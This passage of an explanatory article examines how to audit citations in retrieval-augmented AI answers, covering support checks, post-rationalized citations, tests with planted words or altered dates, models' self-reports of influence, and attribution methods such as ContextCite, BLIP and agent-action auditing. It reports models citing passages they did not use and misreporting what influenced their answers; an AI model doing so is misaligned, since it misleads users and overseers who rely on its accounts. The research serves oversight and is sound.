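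Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words and to reject pages that only shared a topic. With this prompt, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 73.2 percent of the wrong pages in court opinions, up from 59.8 percent, but it also rejected 19.5 percent of valid citations, up from 13.1 percent.

Suppose 10 of 100 citations point to the wrong page. With the ordinary prompt, the judge would flag about 6 of those 10 and about 12 of the 90 valid citations. With the stricter prompt, it would flag about 7 and 18. The reviewer would have to read about 25 citations instead of 18 to find one more error. That may be worth it for a court filing, but most flags would be false alarms under either prompt.

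Support is also harder to check when the source is long. ALCE uses passages of 100 words, while a citation in a commercial product often points to a whole web page. If an audit shortens the page, the judge may not receive the supporting sentence. Onweller and colleagues, for instance, cut pages to 5,000 characters when they checked relevance. Verma suggests that a check may need one step to find the relevant text and another to judge it.

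The system can do some of that work by quoting its sources. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers, uses a program to check that each quotation appears in the cited section, allowing for small differences in format and for omitted words. A language model then judges whether the quotation supports the claim. A claim is certified only if it passes both checks. The program rejects paraphrases, even plausible ones, and the language model has only a few lines to read. However, a short quotation may leave out an exception stated in the next sentence.

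#### Partial support

Many citations support only part of a statement. Suppose the assistant states that the late fee is $25 and that student accounts are exempt, but cites a passage that mentions only the fee. ALCE scores this as 0, the same as a citation to an unrelated passage.

Whether partial support counts can affect the measured support rate more than the choice of system does. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) had three models work on unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,649 citations to sources that exist. The sources fully supported the claim in 37.4 percent of cases and partly supported it in 46.7 percent, so the support rate is 37 percent if only full support counts and 84 percent if partial support counts too. The judge classified the remaining 15.9 percent as wrong papers, while a second judge put that share at 10.6 percent. *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers,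 also describes partial support as frequent.

Partial support also distorts ALCE's precision scores. Suppose the assistant cites a second passage for the same statement that contains both the fee and the exemption. The first passage can't support the statement alone, and the second supports it without the first, so ALCE counts the first as irrelevant. Human raters in the same study gave credit for partial support as long as the citations together covered the statement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE's precision scores can be lower than the human ones for this reason.

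*Verifiable by Construction* reports both a strict and a lenient rate, which seems the best practice. The strict rate is more relevant for a bank's fee or a drug dose, since someone may act on the unsupported half of a sentence.

### When the cited page has changed

An auditor who checked the bank's answer of 3 July against the live page a week later would wrongly mark its citation as unsupported. If the assistant had misread version 3 in June and answered "$25", an auditor making the same check on 10 July would miss the error.

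Audits of web-based systems usually have to fetch the cited pages themselves, so the text they check may differ from what the system read. Onweller and colleagues note that a page may change or disappear after the agent has read it, but did not measure how often this happened. Agnoli and colleagues set aside 2,618 statements, or 10.9 percent of the total, because the pages they could read gave no support and at least one other cited page was unavailable. Even the pages they could read could have differed from the text Google's system used.

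An organisation that stores the exact context can avoid the problem by running the check twice. The first check compares the answer with the stored passages to show whether the assistant reported them correctly. The second compares the answer with the version in force when the customer asked. The answer of 3 July would pass the first check but fail the second, a combination that suggests a stale index. The invented June answer would fail both, regardless of what the live page contains by the time of the audit.

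### A supported answer can still be wrong

Support shows that an answer agrees with its source, but the source may be false. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about documents that contain false information, and it applies equally to genuine documents that are out of date.

The evidence is mixed on whether supported answers are more likely to be right. CORA answered 92.9 percent of questions correctly when at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8 percent when none did. Agnoli and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between the share of supported statements in Google's overviews and the overviews' scores on criteria written by physicians. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. The results may differ because the physicians in the CORA study rated support for the answer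 to the question, while Agnoli and colleagues averaged over every cited statement, including minor ones.

Readers may trust citation support too much if it predicts accuracy only some of the time. In the CORA study, physicians who thought the citations supported the answer were more likely to adopt correct advice, but they were also worse at resisting incorrect advice.

An answer can also have perfect citations and leave out what the reader most needs. If the assistant tells a student that the late fee is $25 and cites the fee policy, recall and precision are both 1 even if the policy's next paragraph exempts students, because neither score accounts for missing statements. These omissions can be large. Google's overviews earned only 21.6 percent of the completeness points in the physicians' criteria.

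In law, a passage may not be enough to support a claim even if it has exactly the right words. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. A ruling from another state, or one that a higher court has since overturned, could pass an entailment test and still be useless to a lawyer.

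Nor does support establish that the model took the statement from the passage it cites.

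## Did the model use the passages it cites?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A stored copy of the context is enough to confirm that the document was there, and a support check can determine, within its error rate, whether the document supports the statement. Establishing a causal effect requires a different kind of test.

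Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the capital of Germany and the context contains two documents. Document 1 names Berlin as the capital, and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes "Berlin" from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may also produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite document 1 because the text matches, which they call post-rationalization. The user sees the same sentence and citation either way. The user could notice a problem only if the model cited document 2, which contains the word "Berlin" but doesn't support the answer.

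A user who only wants to confirm the capital loses little, because document 1 confirms it either way. The difference matters more to the operator because, as with the bank's late fee, how to fix a wrong answer depends on where it came from.

Some systems produce unfaithful citations by design, because they generate the whole answer and then run a separate search for documents to attach. When a model writes its citations along with the answer, they may or may not be faithful.

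### Does the citation follow copied words?

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved passages. They used 1,444 questions from real users and supplied five Wikipedia passages with each. They copied a short statement from the model's answer, usually two to four tokens long, appended it to a different passage, and ran the model again. Adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated passage gives the model no good reason to cite it, so if the model does cite it, it is probably matching words.

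The model cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the words were added to a random passage, in 57 percent when they were added to one it had rated relevant but not cited, and in 55 percent when they were added to one it had cited for something else.

These percentages cover only the reruns that repeated the original statement, 63 to 70 percent of the total. As a share of all reruns, the 12 percent (116 of 936) would be about 9 percent, and the 57 percent would be 36 to 40 percent. Wallat and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume, without testing it, that the added words don't change how the model arrives at its answer.

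### A reproduction with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (September 2026) repeated the test on four open models. These were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other teams had trained from it with reinforcement learning (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search). During that training, a program scored the agents' outputs, mainly on whether the final answer matched a reference answer, and the training made high-scoring outputs more likely.

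Khan and Bhuyan took about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions (NQ), QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, and RAGTruth uses text from the web. All four models received the same five passages for each question and a prompt that required exactly one citation per sentence. A program then took the longest four-word sequence, by character count, from a cited sentence, appended it to another passage, and ran the model again.

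When asked who played the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the base model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still in the context.

The model might sometimes cite the altered passage even without the copied words. To allow for this, Khan and Bhuyan compare each run with a control, which uses the same context minus those words:

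attributable rate = *P*(cited | words added) − *P*(cited | control).

The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites. The table shows the base model's results on NQ.

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited in the control | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited for the claim | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Taken from a different question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
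| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |

The zero in the first row follows from the design. Removing the words restores the original context, so with random sampling off, the control run reproduces the first answer. Khan and Bhuyan had picked the passage because the model didn't cite it for that claim.

The last row counts any citation to the passage, whichever sentence it is attached to. The raw rate of 84 percent is high because Khan and Bhuyan picked passages that the answer already cited, so it is not evidence of frequent post-rationalization. The control rate is 100 percent for the same reason, which means the copied words made a citation slightly less likely. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the same claim, they found an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points across the datasets, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

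It is unclear how much this artefact affects the 55 percent figure for Command R+. Wallat and colleagues intended to count citations for the same statement, which would avoid most of the artefact, but they ran no control.

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses passages that the model had retrieved but not cited for the claim. The rates, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
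|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

All four models have much lower rates on RAGTruth, which has longer answers and different source text. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains the lower rates, but a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

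#### Rewarding only the answer

There is no clear evidence that training the agents for correct answers also made their citations more faithful, which would have lowered their rates of unfaithful citation below the base model's. Search-R1's rate differed from the base model's by −1.2 to +4.3 points and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8, and every confidence interval for these differences included zero. R-Search's rate was higher than the base model's on all four datasets. Its increase of 3.0 points on RAGTruth was statistically significant, but it was not significant in two other versions of the test.

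On NQ, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points, half the base model's rate of 14 percent, so it could have missed a useful improvement. The interval for Search-R1 on NQ runs from −6.9 to +4.2 points, so training may have cut the rate to about 7 percent. The RAGTruth intervals are much narrower and allow an improvement of at most 0.7 points.

The lack of improvement is unsurprising because the agents' rewards don't depend on citations. R-Search's reward also includes steps in its search, but an agent that answers correctly and cites the wrong passage still gets the full reward.

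The comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of training data, because the agents differ from the base model in both and no fourth model was trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. The agents were trained to search, but Khan and Bhuyan prevented them from doing so. This may be why Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model. The result covers one small base model with fixed passages, and an agent that chooses its own passages might cite differently.

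### What does a moved citation prove?

In the Joker example, the second citation is wrong because the cited episode is unrelated to the film. The test doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have produced "Heath Ledger" from training, or it may have taken the name from the Ledger article, which was in the context both times, and then chosen the citation by matching words.

Khan and Bhuyan note that citing the altered passage could also count as following instructions, since their prompt told the model to use only the passages and the altered passage does contain the claim's words. This explanation seems a poor fit for the Joker example, where the copied words end before the role, but it may fit cases where four words contain the whole fact. They have not checked by hand how often such cases occur.

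The rate measures how often citations moved when someone planted words, which was about one in seven on NQ and HAGRID. It is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although Khan and Bhuyan sometimes describe it that way. The original citation to the Ledger article may have been faithful, and a citation that stays in place may still be post-rationalized if the original passage is the better match.

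#### Evidence from inside a model

Answering and citing may be partly separate processes. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on each of a set of simple questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which ones affected whether the model started a citation.

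The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the subject of the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Strengthening the relevant components by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.

Matching names in this way would help explain why copied words attract citations. It might also explain why, in both planting studies, the words attracted more citations in relevant passages than in random ones, since relevant passages already share names with the question. But van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also tested only one small model, mostly with one short document at a time.

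#### Testing for memory

A more direct test changes the passages to contradict what the model learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the new answer contains the false value, the model used the passages, and if it contains the original value, the model used its training.

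For instance, when the passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* were changed to give the year as 1952, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1977. It cited three of the changed passages, none of which still contained 1977.

By this test, the share of answers that came from training ranged from 1.2 percent for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model in Khan and Bhuyan's study, and 13.3 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from training included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

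These rates depend on how believable the false value is. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 4.6 percent when Abbas and colleagues moved the year by two to five years, and rose to 16.3 percent when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects a date that far off is arguably behaving sensibly. An earlier version of the test mistakenly left the passage titles unchanged, so the model could still read the true year there. This raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B to 18.7 percent.

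Abbas and colleagues also asked the questions without any passages. Qwen2.5-7B could supply 220 of the values from training alone, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them (87 percent). *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that four of five models followed a single supplied source roughly 94 to 100 percent of the time. Even when a citation moves and the model could have known the answer, the answer probably comes from the passages more often than from training. Neither result shows where the answer comes from when the passages and the training agree, because both may then contribute.

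An entailment model did no better than chance at telling which answers came from training. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. But in this test the cited passages contained a different year from the one in the answer, which a good checker should have noticed, so much of the failure seems to lie with the entailment model. Even a better checker would be little help in normal use, because the passage would often contain the right year and so support an answer the model had recalled from training.

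The bank could try the same test on its late-fee answer, since the test requires only the stored context and access to the model. The bank would change "$35" to, say, "$32" in every passage and title and run the request again. An answer of "$32" would suggest that the original figure came from the passages, while "$35" would suggest that it came from the model's training.

### Do larger models cite more faithfully?

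There is little evidence on larger models. Command R+ is large but dates from 2024, and the largest model in the two 2026 studies has 14 billion parameters. Among the Qwen models, the share of answers that came from training rose with model size, but five small models are a weak basis for predicting what a frontier model would do.

Larger models may also handle the conflict differently. In about a quarter of its answers, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the false value from the passages but added that the source seemed wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version did this once. If frontier models do this more often, their users will at least learn of conflicts that smaller models rarely mention.

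The closest test of frontier models concerns users' suggestions. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked each model to end its response with a line naming the information it had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but in at most one of four runs without it.

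Nine of the eleven models credited only 1 to 31 percent of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent, but it also credited 23 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited 71 percent of influential suggestions and 65 percent of non-influential ones. Zhou and colleagues score each model by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions it credits and the share of non-influential ones it doesn't. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at (0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66. Guessing would score 0.50.

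A model might report its use of retrieved passages more accurately than its use of a user's suggestion, because developers often train models to cite passages. Still, these results give little reason to assume that a more capable model will accurately report what influenced its answer.

### Can training make citations faithful?

Some developers already reward models for their citations, but mostly based on whether the cited passage supports the statement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a training method for research agents, uses a language model to judge this. A post-rationalized citation, which the model adds after writing the statement from memory, would still receive full credit if the passage supported the statement.

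Citation rewards may also do little for the rest of the answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) split the training of a research agent into two runs partway through, one with a citation reward and one without. The run without it scored slightly higher on average across four benchmarks, 61.2 to 60.6. Those averages don't measure whether the agent used the passages it cited.

*SelfCite* takes influence into account. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, score a citation by how the probability of a statement changes when the model has only the cited sentences, or everything except them. For a statement *r*, a context *C* and cited sentences *E*, the reward is

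log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*).

Suppose the probability of the model producing a statement is 0.8 with only the cited sentences and 0.1 without them. The reward is the difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities, about 2.1. If the model can produce the statement from training, the probability without the cited sentences might be 0.7, and the reward falls to about 0.13. But the method keeps the best of up to ten candidate citations, so a statement from training would usually still get a citation.

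Training and selection with this reward raised a combined score for citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 79.1. The judge, GPT-4o, assessed only support, so the gain doesn't establish that the citations became more faithful. Abbas and colleagues tested similar scores on their own data and found that the scores only weakly distinguished answers the model recalled from training from those it based on passages, at 0.59 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

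Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test as a penalty during training, but have not tried it. A program would copy words from the model's answer into an uncited passage, run the model again and lower the score if the citation moved to that passage. One risk is that the model would learn to ignore copied words at the end of a passage, where the test always puts them, without getting better at citing what it used.

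CREDIT, a training method developed by Zhou and colleagues, has produced the strongest results so far. They remove each piece of information in turn, rerun the model to see whether its answer depended on that piece, and correct the model's closing statement to match. They then train the model on the corrected responses. When the information was a user's suggestion, this training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the influence in its written reasoning, the balanced accuracy of its final answers remained at 0.50.

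The training examples included retrieved passages, tool results and answers from other AI systems, and the improvement partly carried over to passages from another benchmark. When the examples contained only users' suggestions, the model became worse at reporting other kinds of influence. Even with the full training, it was wrong in about one response in six, mostly because it confused agreeing with a source with depending on it.

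CREDIT also defines dependence strictly. If the model would have answered "Berlin" without document 1, the correct closing statement is that it relied on nothing, even if it read the document. That statement is useful to an investigator, but a user who wants to check the answer still needs the link to document 1. A system built this way would have to cite a source where the reader can check the answer and separately note whether the answer depended on that source.

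## How can the influence of each passage on an answer be measured?

Context attribution scores each part of the context by its influence on the model's output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) distinguishes this "contributive" attribution from "corroborative" attribution, which looks for text that supports a statement. The two give different results when a model misreads its source. Suppose a policy sets a $35 fee for a second missed payment, and the assistant tells a customer that the fee applies to the first. A corroborative check finds no passage that supports the statement, but a measure of influence should still identify the sentence the assistant misread.

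Several methods rely on *v*(*S*), the probability that the model gives its original answer when the context contains only the passages in the set *S*. To compute it, a program gives the model the reduced context followed by the original answer and multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This takes one pass through the model and generates no new text, but the provider has to expose the probabilities. If the provider returns only text, an investigator can ask the question many times with the reduced context and count how often the answer stays the same, which is slower and less precise.

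To score one statement in a longer answer, the program uses the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the answer up to that point. Including the earlier part of the answer can hide some of a passage's influence. If the assistant writes "$35" in its first sentence and repeats it in its third, the model can copy the figure from the first sentence, so the policy passage may appear to have little effect on the third.

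### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes a passage and measures how far the probability falls. If *N* is the full set of passages, the score of passage *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

A context with 30 passages needs 31 passes, one with the full context and one with each passage removed. The score is easy to interpret because it describes what would have happened if that passage alone had been missing.

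It fails when either of two passages would be enough, as with BayTours and its two boat tours. Suppose the fee policy and a help page in the context both state the $35 fee, and the probability of "$35" is 0.1 with neither passage and 0.9 with either or both. Removing just one leaves the probability at 0.9, so each scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, even though removing both would lower the probability to 0.1. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) raises the same objection for training data, where two copyright owners with nearly identical works could both receive no royalties.

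Retrieval often returns duplicate passages, because the passages most similar to a question tend to be similar to one another.

### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, handles duplicates better. The program starts with an empty context, adds the passages one at a time, and notes how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. For *n* passages, the score of passage *i* is

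φᵢ = (1 / *n*!) × the sum, over all orders, of [*v*(passages before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(passages before *i*)].

With two passages there are only two orders:

| Order | Added by the policy | Added by the help page |
|---|---|---|
| Policy first | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Help page first | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scores add up to 0.8, the difference between the full context and an empty one. Shapley values always have this property.

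However, the average doesn't show how the passages work together. Suppose instead that the answer needs both passages, because one gives the customer's account type and the other gives the fee for that type. The probability is then 0.9 with both passages and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever passage is added second contributes the full 0.8, so each passage's Shapley value is again 0.4.

| | Each alone | Both | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
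|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both passages are needed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Shapley values alone don't show whether correcting one passage would have prevented the error. Correcting one would have worked if the error depended on both passages, but not if either was enough to cause it. Reporting both scores resolves this when there are two passages.

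The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation needs *v* for every subset of the passages. There are 256 subsets for 8 passages and more than a billion for 30. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. One step in its method also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because documents collected for one question tend to overlap.

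### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite estimates influence from a small sample of subsets. It usually works with sentences and proceeds in four steps:

1. Remove a random set of sentences from the context, with each sentence equally likely to stay or go.
2. Compute the probability *f* of the original answer with what remains.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the result from which sentences were present.

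The formula is

log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The left side stretches probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, onto a scale without limits, which suits a linear formula better.

ContextCite can fit 98 weights to only 32 results because few sentences usually matter. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and so sets most of them to zero. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough to identify the two sentences out of 98 that accounted for most of the answer.

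Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and summarization with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models from 2024. They removed the sentences that ContextCite and other methods ranked highest and measured how far the answer's probability fell. ContextCite, fitted to 32 random removals, matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. They also tested how well each method's scores predicted the effect of new random removals. ContextCite did well again, but this test favours it because it fits its weights to the same kind of data.

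The linear formula handles the two duplicates reasonably well. If each of the four subsets appears equally often and the penalty is ignored, each passage gets a weight of about 2.2. The fitted probabilities are 0.25 with neither passage, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both, whereas the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The ranking is right, but the formula can't represent the fact that the second copy adds nothing.

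More copies cause a bigger problem. If five passages repeat the old fee, a random removal drops all five only once in 32 times on average, and the answer's probability falls only then. With 32 removals, there is a 36 percent chance that this never happens, and then all five copies appear to have no influence. Treating the copies as one source and removing them together solves this. A lineage record that stores a hash of each chunk's text makes exact copies easy to find, but finding near-copies requires comparing the wording.

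### Reading the model's internals

A program with access to a model's weights can look for influence without removing each passage in turn. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) propose one such method, MIRAGE, in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They argue that checking an answer with an outside model finds only plausible sources and doesn't explain how the original model generated the answer.

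MIRAGE first identifies the tokens in the answer that depend on the context. It compares the model's predictions for each token with and without the retrieved passages. *LMLineage* describes the measure as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one position in the answer is

*D* = the sum, over all possible tokens *t*, of *p*(*t*) × log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)),

where *p* is the model's prediction with the passages and *q* its prediction without them. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "35" and "25". If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the passages and 0.1 and 0.9 without them, *D* is about 1.76. For a word such as "is", which the model would produce in any case, *D* is close to 0. This step alone is useful, because it shows which parts of an answer would have been much the same with no retrieval at all.

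MIRAGE then traces each shift to particular tokens in the passages, usually with gradients. A gradient measures how much the prediction would change if the numbers that represent an input token changed slightly. The program can compute gradients for all input tokens in one backward pass, which runs the model's calculation in reverse. But the effect of a slight change can differ from the effect of removing a passage, especially when the model would then rely on another passage instead.

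The results may also vary between models. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each earlier token, did almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Those tests included simple attention and gradient scores, but not MIRAGE.

*LMLineage* says MIRAGE needs tens of extra passes per answer, though it describes the second step as removing documents rather than computing gradients. For most organisations, access to the model's internals is the bigger obstacle. A bank that rents its model through a provider's interface can't compute gradients or read attention weights.

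### What is the smallest text that reproduces the answer?

Scores can be hard to act on. A journalist who wants to confirm a name in a long police file needs to know which lines to read, and a list of weights shows this only indirectly. Asking the model to list the relevant sentences isn't reliable either. When Lin and colleagues tested three models, the listed sentences reproduced the answer only 53 to 74 percent of the time.

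An alternative, BLIP, searches for a short extract that makes the same model give the same answer. In BLIP's terminology, such an extract is a verifiable provenance, and it is minimal if removing any one of its sentences changes the answer. BLIP needs only the model's text output, so it also works with models rented from a provider.

Trying every subset of sentences is impossible. Deleting one sentence at a time took more than two hours on scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question. BLIP works in two phases. It first cuts the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by similarity to the question and answer, and adds them in that order until the model gives the original answer again. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points in the ranking.

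The second phase shortens the remaining text. BLIP deletes the last sentence and checks the answer. If the answer doesn't change, it deletes the next two sentences, then four, then eight. When a deletion changes the answer, BLIP restores those sentences and goes back to deleting one sentence at a time. It repeats this until it can delete nothing more.

Lin and colleagues tested their recommended version on five collections of text, with 500 questions each and GPT-4o mini as the main model. The extracts averaged 3 to 11 percent of the text. Finding an extract cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question and took 4 to 10 seconds. Every extract reproduced the answer because the search keeps only extracts that do.

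A test on tables for which the researchers knew the correct source rows is more informative. BLIP returned exactly those rows for 96 to 100 percent of questions, while the models' own lists of source rows were exactly right for 58 to 83 percent. In a study with four documents, eight participants rated BLIP's extracts 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for extracts chosen by similarity.

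An extract that reproduces an answer may still not justify it. In one example, a model correctly states the year a scientific paper was published, but the search may return a reference-list entry for a different paper published that year. The method also suits some questions better than others. If the question asks for the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then 3 alone reproduces the answer, although the average depends on all five numbers.

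With the two duplicates, BLIP returns one and drops the other, because either is enough. One is all a reader needs to check the fee, but a bank that wants to correct every page with the old fee needs both. BLIP can search for up to five separate extracts, which raised the cost to about 1.8 times that of the original question, but it may not find them all.

BLIP also doesn't establish that the model used the extract when it had the full context. Each sentence is necessary within the extract, but removing it from the full context might not change the answer. If the model can answer from its training alone, the smallest extract by this definition is empty. That result would be useful to an investigator if the software reports it plainly.

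#### When adding text changes the answer

A short extract is most useful if the answer doesn't depend on the text around it. Lin and colleagues tested for this dependence by adding random text from the original document back to each extract. On average, the answer stayed the same for about 88 to 94 percent of these larger texts, depending on the model.

The exceptions matter when document versions conflict. Suppose version 3 of the bank's fee policy leads the model to answer "$35", and adding version 4 changes the answer to "$25". If the full context contained both versions and the model still answered "$35", BLIP would return the version 3 passage. That extract would leave out the more important fact, which is that the model also received the correct fee and didn't use it. An investigator therefore also has to read the rest of the stored context.

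### Matching text from outside the model

All the methods so far run a model again. *LMLineage* instead compares the text of an answer with the text that went into the context, while the agent carries on with its work. For each sentence in the output, it searches each input document for the most similar stretch of words, which it calls a window. The score of a window is

(average, over the words in the output sentence, of the best match in the window) × √(window length),

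where a match is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two words. The system then embeds the output sentence and the best window from each document as whole texts, compares them, and assigns the sentence to the document with the closest match.

Line matching, which compares the output with every input sentence, did worse than window matching. A web page in the test might have 1,000 to 6,000 sentences, while the user's question had two or three. With that many sentences, at least one on the web page will probably resemble the output by chance. Window matching uses only the best candidate from each document, so a long page has less of an advantage.

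| Model that wrote the answers | Window matching | Line matching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.66 | 0.57 |

The figures are the share of sentences assigned to the right kind of source. They don't measure whether the system found the right passage. Window matching took 12 to 15 seconds, compared with 206 to 355 seconds for line matching.

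The evidence is thin. The labels cover 71 sentences in answers to ten Chinese questions. A language model generated the initial labels, and an annotator reviewed them. The labelled sentences came from Qwen3.6-35B, but the researchers used those labels to score three other models, each of which generated its own answers. In longer sessions assembled from the same cases, accuracy was 0.55 to 0.63.

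*LMLineage* also reports percentages, such as attributing one sentence 72 percent to the user and 28 percent to the model. The system bases the user's share on text similarity and assigns the rest to the model, so the 28 percent does not measure what the model knew. In the paper's own tests, these percentages poorly predicted which type of source was correct.

#### Why similarity isn't influence

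A similarity score depends only on the text of the passage and the sentence being compared, so it would be the same if a different model had written the sentence or if the model had never received the passage. Similarity is good at finding text that a reader could use to check a statement, but it doesn't measure how much a passage influenced the answer.

It can also miss real influence, such as that of the old memo behind the agent's fee waiver, which the final message didn't mention.

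The text most similar to a question is not always sufficient to reproduce the answer. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the 10 percent of each document most similar to the question, and it reproduced the original answer in 49 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

### What changes when the output is an action?

An action usually combines several decisions, each with its own source. When the bank's agent refunds a late fee, the amount may come from the fee policy, the account number from the customer's message, and the decision to refund at all from the old memo. A single score for each passage would not show which of these decisions the passage influenced.

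*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) starts from an auditor's question. In one example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. If the auditor asks which policy allowed the cancellation, the attribution system should point to a rule in the agent's instructions. If the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, it should point to the customer's request. The system should also list the intermediate steps that carried the information forward.

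Since auditors often can't access the model behind an agent, the method uses small open models of 2 to 3 billion parameters as stand-ins. It gives the stand-in the agent's history and a choice between the real action and an alternative without the detail in question, such as one that doesn't commit to that reservation number. A gradient then shows which parts of the history the choice is most sensitive to. The method gives extra weight to words related to the auditor's question and combines the results into a score for each step. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

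The researchers built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated customer-service and office agents. On 1,041 of these, a combination of three small models identified the source step 64.5 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the whole history and answered directly, did so 60.4 percent of the time. The combined system took 7.4 seconds per question, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.1, the fastest large model tested. Newer large models have since overtaken the ones tested and might do better. No method recovered the exact set of intermediate steps in more than about 31 percent of cases.

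The comparison also included ContextCite and leave-one-out, run on the same small models. With Granite, one of those models, ContextCite ranked the right step first for 38 percent of questions and leave-one-out for 32 percent, compared with 57 percent for the new method. ContextCite needed 64 passes and leave-one-out about 41. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both, because neither received the auditor's question, which often determines which source is correct.

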